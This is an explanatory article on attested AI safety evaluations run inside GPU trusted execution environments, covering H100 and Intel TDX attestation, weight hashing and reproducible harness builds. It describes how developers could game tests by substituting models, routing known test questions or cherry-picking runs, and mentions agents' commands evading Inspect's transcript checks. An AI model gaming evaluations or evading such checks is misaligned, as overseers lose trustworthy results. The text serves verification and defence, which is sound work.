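# Attested execution of AI safety evaluations inside GPU trusted execution environments

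## What an attested evaluation claims, and the tools it rests on

In an attested evaluation, someone tests an AI model inside an isolated part of a computer, and the computer's chips sign a record of the software that ran there. Someone elsewhere can check that record afterwards. The method combines the older ideas of safety evaluation, in which testers give a model questions or tasks and study its responses, and confidential computing, a set of hardware features that cloud companies sell to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud's own staff.

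When a developer releases a model, it often publishes test scores in a document called a system card. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, details of how the developer arrived at the scores can be scant. Suppose a card reports that the model refused 98% of requests for help with weapons. A reader cannot tell whether the developer tested the model it sells or an earlier, more cautious version, what program asked the questions, or whether anyone changed the answers before scoring them. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial model services, points out that paying customers also cannot see what runs behind the service. Handing over the model would let outsiders check, but vendors want to keep their weights and architecture secret.

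The problem became more pressing in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he heads, to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If evaluators' findings are to help set the pace of AI development, people outside the laboratory need a way to check that a finding came from testing the model in question.

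### From a hash to a signed report

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. With the common formula SHA-256, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to a file that produces it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which presents a prototype of an attested evaluation, lists both properties among its requirements. A hash can therefore identify one exact sequence of bytes.

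A developer can use a hash to commit to a model while keeping its weights private. Suppose that on 1 March the developer publishes h = H(W), where H is the hash function and W is the file of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. W is then the committed model. If someone tests a file W′ in May and H(W′) = h, then W′ is identical to the March file. Changing one weight, or compressing the model to fit a smaller machine, changes the hash even if the model's answers hardly differ. An evaluator can commit to a set of questions in the same way, but should first add a long random number to the file, because otherwise anyone could guess a short question and check the guess by hashing it.

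A hash identifies a file but not what a computer did with it. To establish that, the evaluation needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the chip isolates and encrypts so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs in it. If a tenant on a rented server works in a TEE, an administrator who copies the server's memory gets scrambled data instead of the tenant's files. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, adds that the chip disables debugging tools inside the TEE because they would let an operator watch or change a running program.

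On server processors, the TEE can be a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the weights have to travel from the processor to the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that brings it inside a confidential VM's protected boundary and encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the VM. A confidential VM with one or more such GPUs is a GPU enclave.

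The hardware then has to record what it is running. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, which the hardware takes, or which software takes that the hardware has already measured. At start-up each stage measures the next before handing over control, and the chip folds each new hash into a running value by a rule such as

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Say that someone adds a line to the operating system that turns every harmful answer into a refusal. The hash of that component changes, the final value changes with it, and nothing that loads later can restore the old one.

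Measurements are of little use if the operator is the one who passes them on. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by the director of an industry consortium, Bursell imagines asking a colleague to run a program in a TEE because he does not trust the colleague to leave it alone. The colleague says it is running in one, but that assurance is worthless because it comes from the person Bursell distrusts. The chip therefore signs the measurements with its own key, and certificates link that key to the manufacturer (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA). The signed list is the attestation report, and whoever checks it is the verifier.

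Schnabl and colleagues write the content of such a report as (d, PCR, σ). PCR stands for the measurements, σ for the signature over the whole, and d for data that the software inside the TEE chooses to include. The field d looks like a minor convenience, but the rest of the scheme depends on it. (Writers on governance use the word "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness. A chip can vouch for neither; it signs hashes.)

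An old signature stays valid, so a host could run the approved software in March, keep the report, install something else in April and show the March report to everyone who asks. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number such as 7f3a20c5, and accepts only a report with that number in its signed part, which the March report cannot have. Schnabl and colleagues leave protection against such replay out of their published protocols and acknowledge that a real system would need it. Even with a nonce, only the person who picked it can tell that the report is fresh. A journalist who reads the report a year later has to trust the evaluator about when it was made, or some public record of when it appeared.

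The verifier now holds a fresh and genuine report containing a measurement, such as 9c41e7b2. To interpret it, the verifier needs reference values, the published measurements that approved components should have. If the evaluator's list gives 9c41e7b2 for version 1.2 of the test software, the check succeeds. If the measurement is on no list, the verifier should reject the machine. Someone has to compile the list, and someone has to have read the software it covers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of providers who secretly swap one model for another, concludes that this kind of trust requires open-source components and a way to distribute or verify model hashes.

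The last tool withholds secrets from a machine until it has passed these checks. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the software in the TEE generates a new pair of keys, keeps the private key and puts the public one in the field d of its report. The developer checks the report and only then encrypts the weights so that only the private key can decrypt them. The public key has to be inside the signed report, or the host could substitute its own key and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another method, in which a cloud key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to a TEE that has passed attestation. The evaluator can send its questions under the same conditions, so a host that starts altered software cannot decrypt either the weights or the questions.

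### The full claim and its five links

One more term completes the set: the evaluation harness is the program that feeds test items to a model, runs any tools the test needs, collects the answers and may score them. The full claim of an attested evaluation is then that genuine chips in confidential mode ran the agreed, unmodified harness and data on the committed model, that the published result came from that run, and that the public is using the same model. It breaks into five links:

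1. The chips are genuine and in confidential mode.
2. The expected software started.
3. That software loaded the committed weights and the agreed harness and data.
4. The reported result came from that run.
5. The model in public use is the model tested.

The other four links depend on link 1. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a real chip can sign any measurements they like, so physical attacks on encrypted server memory, such as TEE.fail, matter a great deal here.

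Link 3 holds only if a competent person has read the program that link 2 identifies. The start-up measurements cover what the machine loads at start-up, but the weights are usually loaded later. In the Amazon enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used, memory limits forced them to load large files at run time. The GPU's own report covers its firmware and settings, not the weights. The software inside the enclave therefore has to hash the weights itself and write the result into d. A dishonest program could write the committed hash there and load a different model.

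For link 4, Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave sign one report that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. Otherwise, a developer could attach a better score to the report of an honest run. A developer can still run a test twenty times, get twenty valid reports and publish only the one with the best score, because models often pick their words partly at random and scores vary from run to run. Schnabl and colleagues publish results to a transparency log, a public record of reports, but this would prevent such selection only if no run could start without appearing in the log.

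The fifth link concerns what happens after the test, where software checks alone have done badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines two ways to defeat them. A provider can send a random share of requests to a substitute model, which greatly weakens statistical comparison of the answers. It can also recognise well-known test questions and route only those to the genuine model. The study finds no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. It rates TEEs as the most robust defence, though the main obstacle is providers' willingness to adopt them. Other approaches need internal activations or execution logs, which customers of a hosted model do not get, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes.

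Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in a TEE as well. The enclave fetches the audit's report from the log, compares the weHashes, stops if the weights differ, and signs each answer it gives. This would confirm that the public service uses the audited weights, but it would require moving everyday service into enclaves, a far larger undertaking than one test. Even then, the deployed system could differ from the audited one, because a developer can change the system prompt or safety filters without changing the weights.

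### Confidentiality and integrity

Here, confidentiality means that nobody saw the weights or the questions. Integrity means that the right program ran on the right model and that its output reached the reader unchanged. An evaluation can have either property without the other. An enclave can keep the weights and questions secret while running a harness that prints "pass" whatever the model does. A public test of a model with public weights has no secrets, but anyone with enough hardware can repeat it to check the result.

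Attested evaluation depends on integrity, whereas most confidential-computing products are sold for confidentiality. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, for example, is about keeping user data and model weights secret. For user data, it treats as optional the user's ability to verify that the program handling the data is genuine, and it explains that a user without this ability has to trust the model's owner. That may be tolerable for a private chat service, but in a safety evaluation the model's owner is the party under test, so verification is essential. Schnabl and colleagues likewise note that many applications of the technology focus on confidentiality, whereas theirs also uses its integrity guarantees.

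Integrity and confidentiality can conflict. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker she trusts. This improves integrity but weakens confidentiality, because every additional machine holds the weights and the questions, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

But secrecy and integrity are not independent. A developer who has seen the questions can train the model on them, and then even a correctly executed run yields a worthless score. The signing key is also a secret, so if the chip fails to protect it, integrity fails everywhere else. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which reports tests of a Google model with private questions, treats the enclave as a source of low-level guarantees on which the testers must still build a procedure that hides each side's secrets from the other.

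### Developer, evaluator and host

An attested evaluation involves three parties, each with something to protect from the other two: the developer, who owns the model; the evaluator, who supplies the test; and the host, who operates the machine.

The developer wants to keep the weights secret because they were expensive to produce and a thief could copy them in full. It also has the clearest motive to cheat. It might submit a more cautious model than the one it sells, edit the answers, publish only the best of many runs, or steal the questions to train on them.

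An evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, because they lose their value once developers have them. It could also try to steal the model. A test harness needs access to the model, and a malicious one could hide pieces of the weights in what looks like a list of scores. Schnabl and colleagues confine the test code to a sandbox within the enclave and let it output only a single aggregated result, which leaves little room to hide weights. An evaluator with a grudge, or with ties to a rival, might also want the score to look worse than it was.

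Evaluators are probably more tempted to make a model look better than worse, because they depend on developers for access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, while a voluntary standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Attestation cannot give evaluators more time, but it would make it harder to change the score in the developer's favor afterwards.

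The promises of September 2026 have only partly changed this relationship. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House accord committing their companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and let them publish subject to limited redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as participants in a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be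 enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Embedded evaluators may see far more than any attestation report contains, but everyone else still has to trust their account, and a signed report could let outsiders check some of it.

The host, often a cloud company, may want to copy the weights or the questions, or to run cheaper software than it agreed to. Unlike a remote evaluator or developer, it also has physical access to the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design relies on the host to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's signing key. That is reasonable when the host is a neutral company with a reputation to lose, but much less so when the host is also the developer, as can happen with any developer that owns its data centres. In *Double Blind Evals*, for example, the model came from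 Google DeepMind and the H100 enclave ran in Google's own cloud.

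## The NVIDIA H100 attestation report and what it leaves out

An H100 in confidential mode can sign a report about itself. This report is the evidence that the chip is genuine and correctly set up, which is the GPU's half of link 1, but it contains nothing about the model. Following a single attestation from power-on until the GPU accepts work shows why.

NVIDIA has published only parts of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential VM. They altered NVIDIA's open-source driver so that it logged its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted calls from the closed libraries, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Some steps inside the chip are still uncertain. An NVIDIA talk assigns attestation to one of the GPU's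 internal controllers, for example, while the patents assign it to another. (Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, because both controllers lie inside the trusted boundary.)

### From power-on to the ready state

Several small controllers in the GPU start before any customer's program. Permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the first controller, the Foundation Security Processor. The driver in the confidential VM then supplies two firmware images for a second controller, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first image, and the first image checks the second. A host should be unable to install altered firmware, because it cannot produce NVIDIA's signature.

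A valid signature does not show which version is running, however, and old firmware with a known flaw has one too. The measurements and the signing key deal with this. Each H100 leaves the factory with a secret burned into fuses on the chip. According to NVIDIA, no software or firmware ever sees this key, and neither does the host. The GPU does not sign its reports with the fused secret directly. It first derives a second key, the attestation key:

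attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements).

The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a GPU with altered firmware cannot sign with the approved version's key. The chip's permanent identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The driver and the GPU also use SPDM, an industry protocol, to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for the different kinds of traffic between them. The GPU also closes most of its control registers to the host. Gu and colleagues tested how completely it does this by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned some other value. No public document explains what those 1,042 are for.

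The verifier first collects five certificates, two from the GPU (for the attestation key and the device's identity) and three from the driver (for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root). It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a matching chain. It then checks the signatures up to the root and queries NVIDIA's online revocation service to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

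If the chain holds, the verifier sends a 32-byte nonce and the GPU returns the signed report. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a measured component. It also has a data block that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier needs those versions to look up the right reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. A page on the wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists some RIMs by name, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which covers driver version 535.104.05 on the H100's chip.

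The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature on both files, collects the allowed values and compares them with the measurements in the report. If a measurement does not match, the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, software in the VM can switch the GPU to its ready state. The GPU accepts work only after that switch.

### What the report covers

NVIDIA names six kinds of component that the GPU measures and the verifier compares with the manifests:

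- the fixed hardware configuration
- the firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after initialisation
- dynamic states and settings during operation
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- a signed block of proprietary data

Neither the list nor the verification result has an entry for model weights, the programs that run on the GPU, prompts or an evaluation harness. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out every statement that a verifier can return about a GPU, 31 of them in version 3.0. They cover the certificates, the nonce, the driver and VBIOS versions, the hardware model and a unique device number, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and whether the measurements matched. An evaluator who received a perfect result would know that a particular H100 was running approved firmware, but not which AI model or other program it had run, if any.

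"Dynamic states" can't include the customer's program, because theரeport is compared with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds a driver or VBIOS, before it can know what weights a customer will load. NVIDIA also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, after which the VM receives secrets such as the key that decrypts the model, so the weights have usually not reached the GPU when it signs its report.

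The word "driver" in the manifests causes a more dangerous misunderstanding, because NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer describes compiling and loading a modified version of this module. He expected verification to fail, but it passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

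The driver sits between the VM and the GPU, negotiates the keys, and fetches the report on the verifier's behalf. A malicious driver could leak those keys or interfere with the computation while the GPU continued to produce valid reports.

An attestation check can fail even when nobody has cheated. When a memory channel in an H100 goes bad, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable it by blowing a fuse, which changes the hardware measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change and report a mismatch. Because a memory repair could therefore make an honest developer look guilty, an evaluation agreement would need a rule for failed attestations, such as updating the driver and repeating the check.

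### Online and local verification

Someone has to make the comparison with the manifests, and NVIDIA offers two main ways to do it. Its online service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), receives the GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed token with the verdict. The alternative is a local verifier, a program that makes the same comparison inside the confidential VM. (NVIDIA also sells a version that large customers can run on their own premises.)

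NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the online service "highest" for security and the local verifier "high". It also says the local verifier has "zero network dependencies after setup". That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, which says the program still uses NVIDIA's cloud services for manifests and revocation checks. Intel's attestation service also has a local option for NVIDIA GPUs, and Intel (2026) acknowledges the same dependence. Running the verifier locally removes the request to NVIDIA for a verdict, but NVIDIA still decides which measurements count as good and which certificates are still valid.

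For an outsider, the more important difference is whose program she has to trust. With NRAS, she checks NVIDIA's signature on the token and trusts NVIDIA's service to have made the comparison properly. The local verifier runs inside a machine that the developer may operate, so she can rely on its result only if she can establish that the program was genuine, which she can't do from the GPU's report.

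Someone checking an evaluation does not have to rely on another party's verdict. The raw report and its certificates are signed, so the VM could publish them with the manifests and revocation responses, and anyone could repeat the comparison on their own machine. This seems better than keeping only the attestation token when people may dispute a safety evaluation months later. Publishing the certificates reduces privacy because they uniquely identify the GPU. NVIDIA also collects those identities when someone uses its attestation service.

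### What the processor signs

According to Intel, a GPU "on its own is not a complete TEE". An H100 can enter confidential mode only together with a confidential VM on the server's processor. The VM holds almost everything the GPU's report omits: the driver, the software that serves the model, the harness and, at first, the weights. The processor's report, which on Intel machines is the TDX quote, covers the VM.

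The Greek security firm CENSUS examined such quotes in 2025 on Google Cloud, using early-access machines with Intel processors and H100s. Its report, *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), is especially useful here because the firm tried to predict the measurements from public material as well as reading them.

| Field in the quote | What it records | What CENSUS could confirm |
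|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates confidential VMs | Nothing independently: Intel offered no way to rebuild the module and compare hashes |
| MRTD | The VM's memory at launch, typically its start-up firmware | Matched with a Google tool, but Google does not publish the firmware's source |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four running values that software extends during start-up and afterwards | RTMR1 matched exactly; CENSUS did not compute RTMR0 in advance; RTMR2 stayed at zero, as it expected |
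| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the VM chooses | Carried the client's nonce and the hash of a certificate |

MRTD is the launch measurement, fixed once the VM starts, and the RTMRs are the run-time measurements. CENSUS packed the operating system's kernel, initial files and start-up settings into one image, calculated what the registers should contain, and found the expected value in RTMR1. For the software in that image, an outsider can therefore do the check that link 2 requires.

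A confidential VM needs a small Intel program outside the VM, the quoting enclave, to sign its quotes. The VM gets a local report from the processor, valid only on that machine, and passes it to the enclave, which signs the quote with a key that traces back to Intel's root certificate. CENSUS rebuilt this enclave from source and got the same hash as Intel's signed version, so outsiders can inspect at least one of the programs they have to trust. The attacks on server memory mentioned earlier, such as TEE.fail, target the keys this signature depends on.

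The verifier must also check that the quote does not mark the VM as debuggable.

The hash of the weights has to go in REPORTDATA, the field that Schnabl and colleagues call d. The processor signs whatever the VM puts there without interpreting it.

### Tying the two reports together

An outsider who holds a good quote from a confidential VM and a good report from an H100 still has to check that the H100 is attached to that VM. A dishonest host could attach a GPU without confidential mode to the VM and keep a genuine, correctly configured H100 idle in another rack. When the outsider sends a nonce, the host can forward it to the idle H100 and return a valid report. The nonce proves that the report is new, but not that the GPU that produced it did the work.

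The SPDM session closes this gap. The driver in the VM authenticates the GPU when it negotiates the session keys, and it fetches the report over the same session. The VM then uses keys derived from that session to encrypt the weights and commands it sends to the GPU. If the report came from an idle H100 in another rack, that H100 would have to receive the weights and do the computation itself.

But this protects the outsider only if the driver has not been tampered with. A modified driver could send the work to one GPU and fetch the report from another, and the forum thread shows that NVIDIA's check would not detect the modification. The assurance therefore has to come through the Intel processor, whose quote identifies the software in the VM. If that software is the approved version, it has checked the GPU it is using.

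CENSUS built this chain by hand because Intel's combined attestation of processor and GPU did not yet work on Google Cloud. Its client sent a nonce to a server program in the VM. The server generated a new key pair and a certificate, and requested a TDX quote with the nonce and the certificate's hash in REPORTDATA. The client checked the quote against Intel's root certificate and the measurements against known values. It then opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server at the other end was using the certificate hashed in the quote. The server then confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode, out of development mode and ready, attested it through NRAS, and returned the token over that connection. The client uploaded its workload over the same connection only after checking the token.

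The certificate links the VM and GPU evidence. Its private key exists only inside the measured VM, so the GPU token must have come from that VM. The one weakness in the chain is that the server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server's code to ensure that the GPU evidence was fresh. A stricter version could compute the GPU's nonce from the client's, which would let the client check freshness herself.

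CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended, and its objections concern how much an outsider can verify. It stressed the closed firmware, the TDX module that nobody outside could rebuild, and the unmeasured kernel driver. It recommended checking the driver on the processor's side with Linux features such as dm-verity, which compares every block of a disk with a tree of hashes. If the top hash is among the VM's measured start-up settings, the quote covers the whole disk, including the driver. The driver therefore has to be on the disk before launch. In CENSUS's own set-up, a script installed the drivers at first boot, so a measurement taken at launch couldn't identify them.

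CENSUS found that a driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM's operating system. The VM also had to set the GPU to the ready state again after every reboot, and the attestation report does not record that state. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's verification service and reported it to Intel. It did not consider the bug malicious, but saw it as a good reason for clients to compare the service's token with the original quote instead of accepting the service's verdict.

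Combined attestation has since become an ordinary product feature. Intel's documentation of June 2026 describes a single request that covers a TDX VM and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the processor's quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS and puts both results into one token. According to a 2026 NVIDIA post, NRAS also checks the processor's measurements, so a verifier should find out which company checked which half. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for serving language models on Intel TDX and H100s, also builds on combined attestation. Putting both results in one token doesn't show that the two chips worked together, because that still depends on the driver and the other software in the VM.

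Models too large for one H100 run across several GPUs, each with its own report, that exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between processor and GPU but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink traffic.

### How a weight hash reaches a signed report

With these pieces, a complete proof is possible in principle. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each has 16 GB of weights, in four files, which fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. The developer has published h_W, the hash of the weights, and the evaluator has published h_E, the hash of the harness and questions together. An outsider sends a nonce N. The confidential VM's disk image contains the driver, the serving software and a small program, here called the loader, and dm-verity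 ties the whole image to the measured start-up settings.

1. The VM starts. The processor records the virtual firmware in MRTD, and the start-up software extends the RTMRs. This will establish link 2, and the processor's half of link 1, once the outsider has checked the signed quote. She is believing Intel's chip, the TDX module and the cloud's firmware.

2. The driver opens a session with the GPU and the loader has the GPU attested, using a nonce computed from N. It keeps the signed report, whose hash is h_G, and switches the GPU to ready. This establishes the GPU's half of link 1. The outsider is believing NVIDIA's hardware and firmware, and also the driver and the loader, which she can do because step 1 identified them.

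3. The loader copies the four weight files into the VM's protected memory, hashes each one, and hashes the four results together to get h_W. It then sends the GPU those same bytes from memory. If it read the files from disk a second time, the host could swap them between the two readings. This gives the weights' part of link 3, and it rests entirely on the loader.

4. The loader fetches the harness and questions, hashes them to get h_E and starts the test, which completes link 3. It rests on the loader again, and on the serving software, which has to pass the questions to the model in the GPU's memory and not to some other program.

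5. The harness writes its result, and the loader hashes it to get h_R. This is link 4. The outsider is now believing the harness as well.

6. The loader fills in REPORTDATA. With SHA-256 each of the five values takes 32 bytes, 160 in all, and the field holds 64. So the loader computes

   REPORTDATA = SHA-512(N ‖ h_W ‖ h_E ‖ h_G ‖ h_R),

   which is exactly 64 bytes long, and publishes the five values next to the quote. Intel's quoting enclave signs the quote.

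The outsider makes all her checks without seeing the weights or the questions. She checks Intel's certificates and signature, compares MRSEAM, MRTD and the RTMRs with the reference values, and confirms that the VM was not debuggable. She computes the SHA-512 hash of the five published values and compares it with REPORTDATA. She looks for her own nonce in the list, compares h_W and h_E with the hashes that the developer and the evaluator published, and checks whether the announced result hashes to h_R. She also checks the GPU's report as described above.

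Two attempts at cheating show how the measurements and REPORTDATA depend on each other. If the developer puts a more cautious model on the disk, the loader computes a different hash and the comparison with h_W fails. If the developer instead alters the loader so that it always writes the published h_W, REPORTDATA looks correct, but the altered loader changes the disk's top hash, which changes an RTMR.

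Step 4 helps an evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the code a confidential VM starts with is not secret, because the processor needs it unencrypted to begin. A small public loader can fetch the rest from encrypted storage. The evaluator can let everyone read the loader while keeping the questions hidden, but the launch measurement then identifies only the loader, and outsiders see only a hash of the questions.

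Nothing in the quote concerns link 5: the developer could serve the public a different model the same afternoon.

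## Building an evaluation harness whose code can be checked

A matching hash identifies the software that ran but does not show what that software does. For example, Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used to mark a correct multiple-choice answer wrong if the model put the letter in bold, because its scorer did not recognise the letter. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), version 0.3.264 fixed this in September. Two enclaves running the versions before and after the fix could both produce valid attestation reports but publish different scores for identical answers.

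Somebody therefore has to read the program's source code, and an outsider needs a way to connect the code that person read to the measurement in the processor's quote. Inspect is a useful example because its code is public and safety researchers increasingly use it. It provides the general harness code, but the tests are often in a separate package, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), so a reviewer may have to read both.

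### From source code to launch measurement

The reviewer starts from a commit, a saved state of the project in the version-control system Git. Its identifier is a hash that depends on every file, so it specifies the exact code she read. Git's default hash formula is old, and researchers have found ways to make two different files with the same hash, so she would do well to publish a SHA-256 hash of the source archive too. Producing the same archive twice takes some care. *Reproducible source archives*, a guide for the open-source data-access library Apache OpenDAL, tells packagers to work from a clean copy and to turn off Git's conversion of line endings, which can differ between operating systems.

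Inspect's own code is only part of what runs. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) requires 41 other packages but does not fix the exact version of any of them. For example, it accepts pydantic 2.13.0 or later and any version of numpy. The versions an ordinary user gets therefore depend on when she installs Inspect. An attested test needs a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. UK AISI keeps one for Inspect's developers, but the usual installation command does not use it.

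The next step turns source and packages into an image, a single bundle with the program and everything it needs to run. The build should be reproducible, meaning that anyone who follows the same build process from the same source gets the same bytes. The developers of Dangerzone, a program for opening suspicious documents safely, build their image reproducibly because they distrust the registries that distribute it (Dangerzone, *Reproducing the reproducible images*, 2026).

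Small things can spoil it. Suppose an evaluator and a developer build the same commit of a harness with a script that writes the time into a file and installs the newest pydantic. The versions and hashes here are invented:

| Build | Time in the image | pydantic | Image hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, Monday | 09:00:00 | 2.13.0 | 5be1… |
| Developer, Monday | 09:00:07 | 2.13.0 | c83f… |
| Developer, Thursday | 14:20:31 | 2.13.1 | 07da… |
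| Both, with time and version fixed | Time of the commit | 2.13.0 | e492… |

Monday's two images behave identically, but their hashes differ as completely as they would if one contained a back door. Thursday's image might behave differently. Once the script uses the commit time and a locked version of pydantic, both parties get e492…. Microsoft does something similar for CCF, its framework for applications that run in TEEs. According to Microsoft's *Reproducible Build*, each official release comes with a script that repeats the build and a small file that names the container image, the snapshot time and the Git commit.

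If two builders who distrust each other get the same hash, neither can have tampered with the build alone. The remaining danger is a compromised tool that both use, such as a compiler that adds a back door to a program whose source is clean. *Verifying Go Reproducible Builds* describes rebuilding the Go programming language's tools on two operating systems with two different C compilers. The bytes matched every time except in the macOS versions, which contain signatures that only Google's private key can make. The paper concludes that a compiler back door is "vanishingly unlikely". NVIDIA's closed libraries pose a harder problem in a GPU enclave, because both builders can require the same file but neither can rebuild it from source.

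Making some projects' builds reproducible would take a lot of work. *Attestable builds* (Beresford, 2025) instead proposes running the build in a TEE, with the hardware attesting that a given source snapshot produced a given file. This suits an attested evaluation because its readers already rely on such hardware. However, an attacker with one extracted signing key might then forge the records of both the build and the test.

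Most outsiders will never rebuild anything. For them the builder signs a provenance statement, such as "image e492… came from commit 3fa9…, built by the workflow release.yml". Three projects contribute to such a statement:

- in-toto supplies the format, which attaches claims to a file's hash.
- SLSA sets out what the statement should contain about the source and the build, and grades build processes by how hard their statements are to forge.
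- Sigstore handles the signature. It issues a short-lived certificate to an identity, which can be an automated workflow, and enters the signature in a public log.

The log matters most when the evaluator is under suspicion. An evaluator could build a more lenient harness for a favoured developer and give it a valid signature. If verifiers accept only signatures that appear in the log, that second harness image will leave a public record.

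PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, accepts two kinds of attestation. According to PyPI's *Attestation internals*, a publish attestation identifies the workflow that published a package, while SLSA provenance traces the package back to its source. Neither shows that anyone has read the code, so a malicious program can still have valid provenance.

Finally, the processor's launch measurement has to cover the image. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by a company that runs Kubernetes (a common system for managing containers) on confidential VMs, explains that the company's machines start first and receive their containers later, so two machines running different containers can have the same launch measurement. An evaluator who carefully reviewed a harness and then deployed it this way would get a valid quote that doesn't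 cover the harness. The harness has to be in the image that the processor measures, or a program in that image has to hash the harness before starting it, as the loader in the previous section does.

### Whether Inspect's releases are signed or reproducible

In May 2026, UK AISI uploaded versions 0.3.220 and 0.3.226 of *inspect-ai* with twine, a general upload tool, and PyPI's entries show no attestation for either. PyPI prefers Trusted Publishing, in which it accepts uploads from a workflow that the project has registered. Projects get attestations by default only if they use Trusted Publishing from GitHub with a particular upload tool (PyPI, 2024). UK AISI did not use Trusted Publishing for those versions, or for 0.3.228 later that month. It could easily add attestations without switching, since twine can upload them too, according to PyPI's *Producing attestations*.

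PyPI publishes a SHA-256 hash of every file. With it, a user can check that she has the same file as everyone else, but not that UK AISI built it from the public source.

UK AISI calls its lockfile a "reproducible development resolution", meaning that developers who use it install the same dependencies. This does not guarantee that two people who build a release get the same bytes. The package pages include neither a build file like Microsoft's nor hashes from a second builder.

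This matters less because an evaluator can build her own image from the public source at a chosen commit instead of using the packaged release. Most of Inspect is Python, which people can read directly. Since October, the changelog has given a commit identifier for most changes, which helps a reviewer find the relevant code.

Inspect's frequent releases are harder to handle. UK AISI released twelve versions in September 2026 alone. An evaluator can review one version and freeze it, but then she also freezes its faults. For example, the release of 28 October stopped agents' commands from evading the transcript and output checks. If she had frozen the previous version, its hash would still match, but commands could still evade those checks. The parties could agree on an expiry date for each reviewed version. They could also reduce the amount of code to review by removing parts of Inspect that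 a test in one enclave doesn't need, such as the log viewer and the connections to dozens of commercial model services.

### Apple's server images and OPAQUE's matching builds

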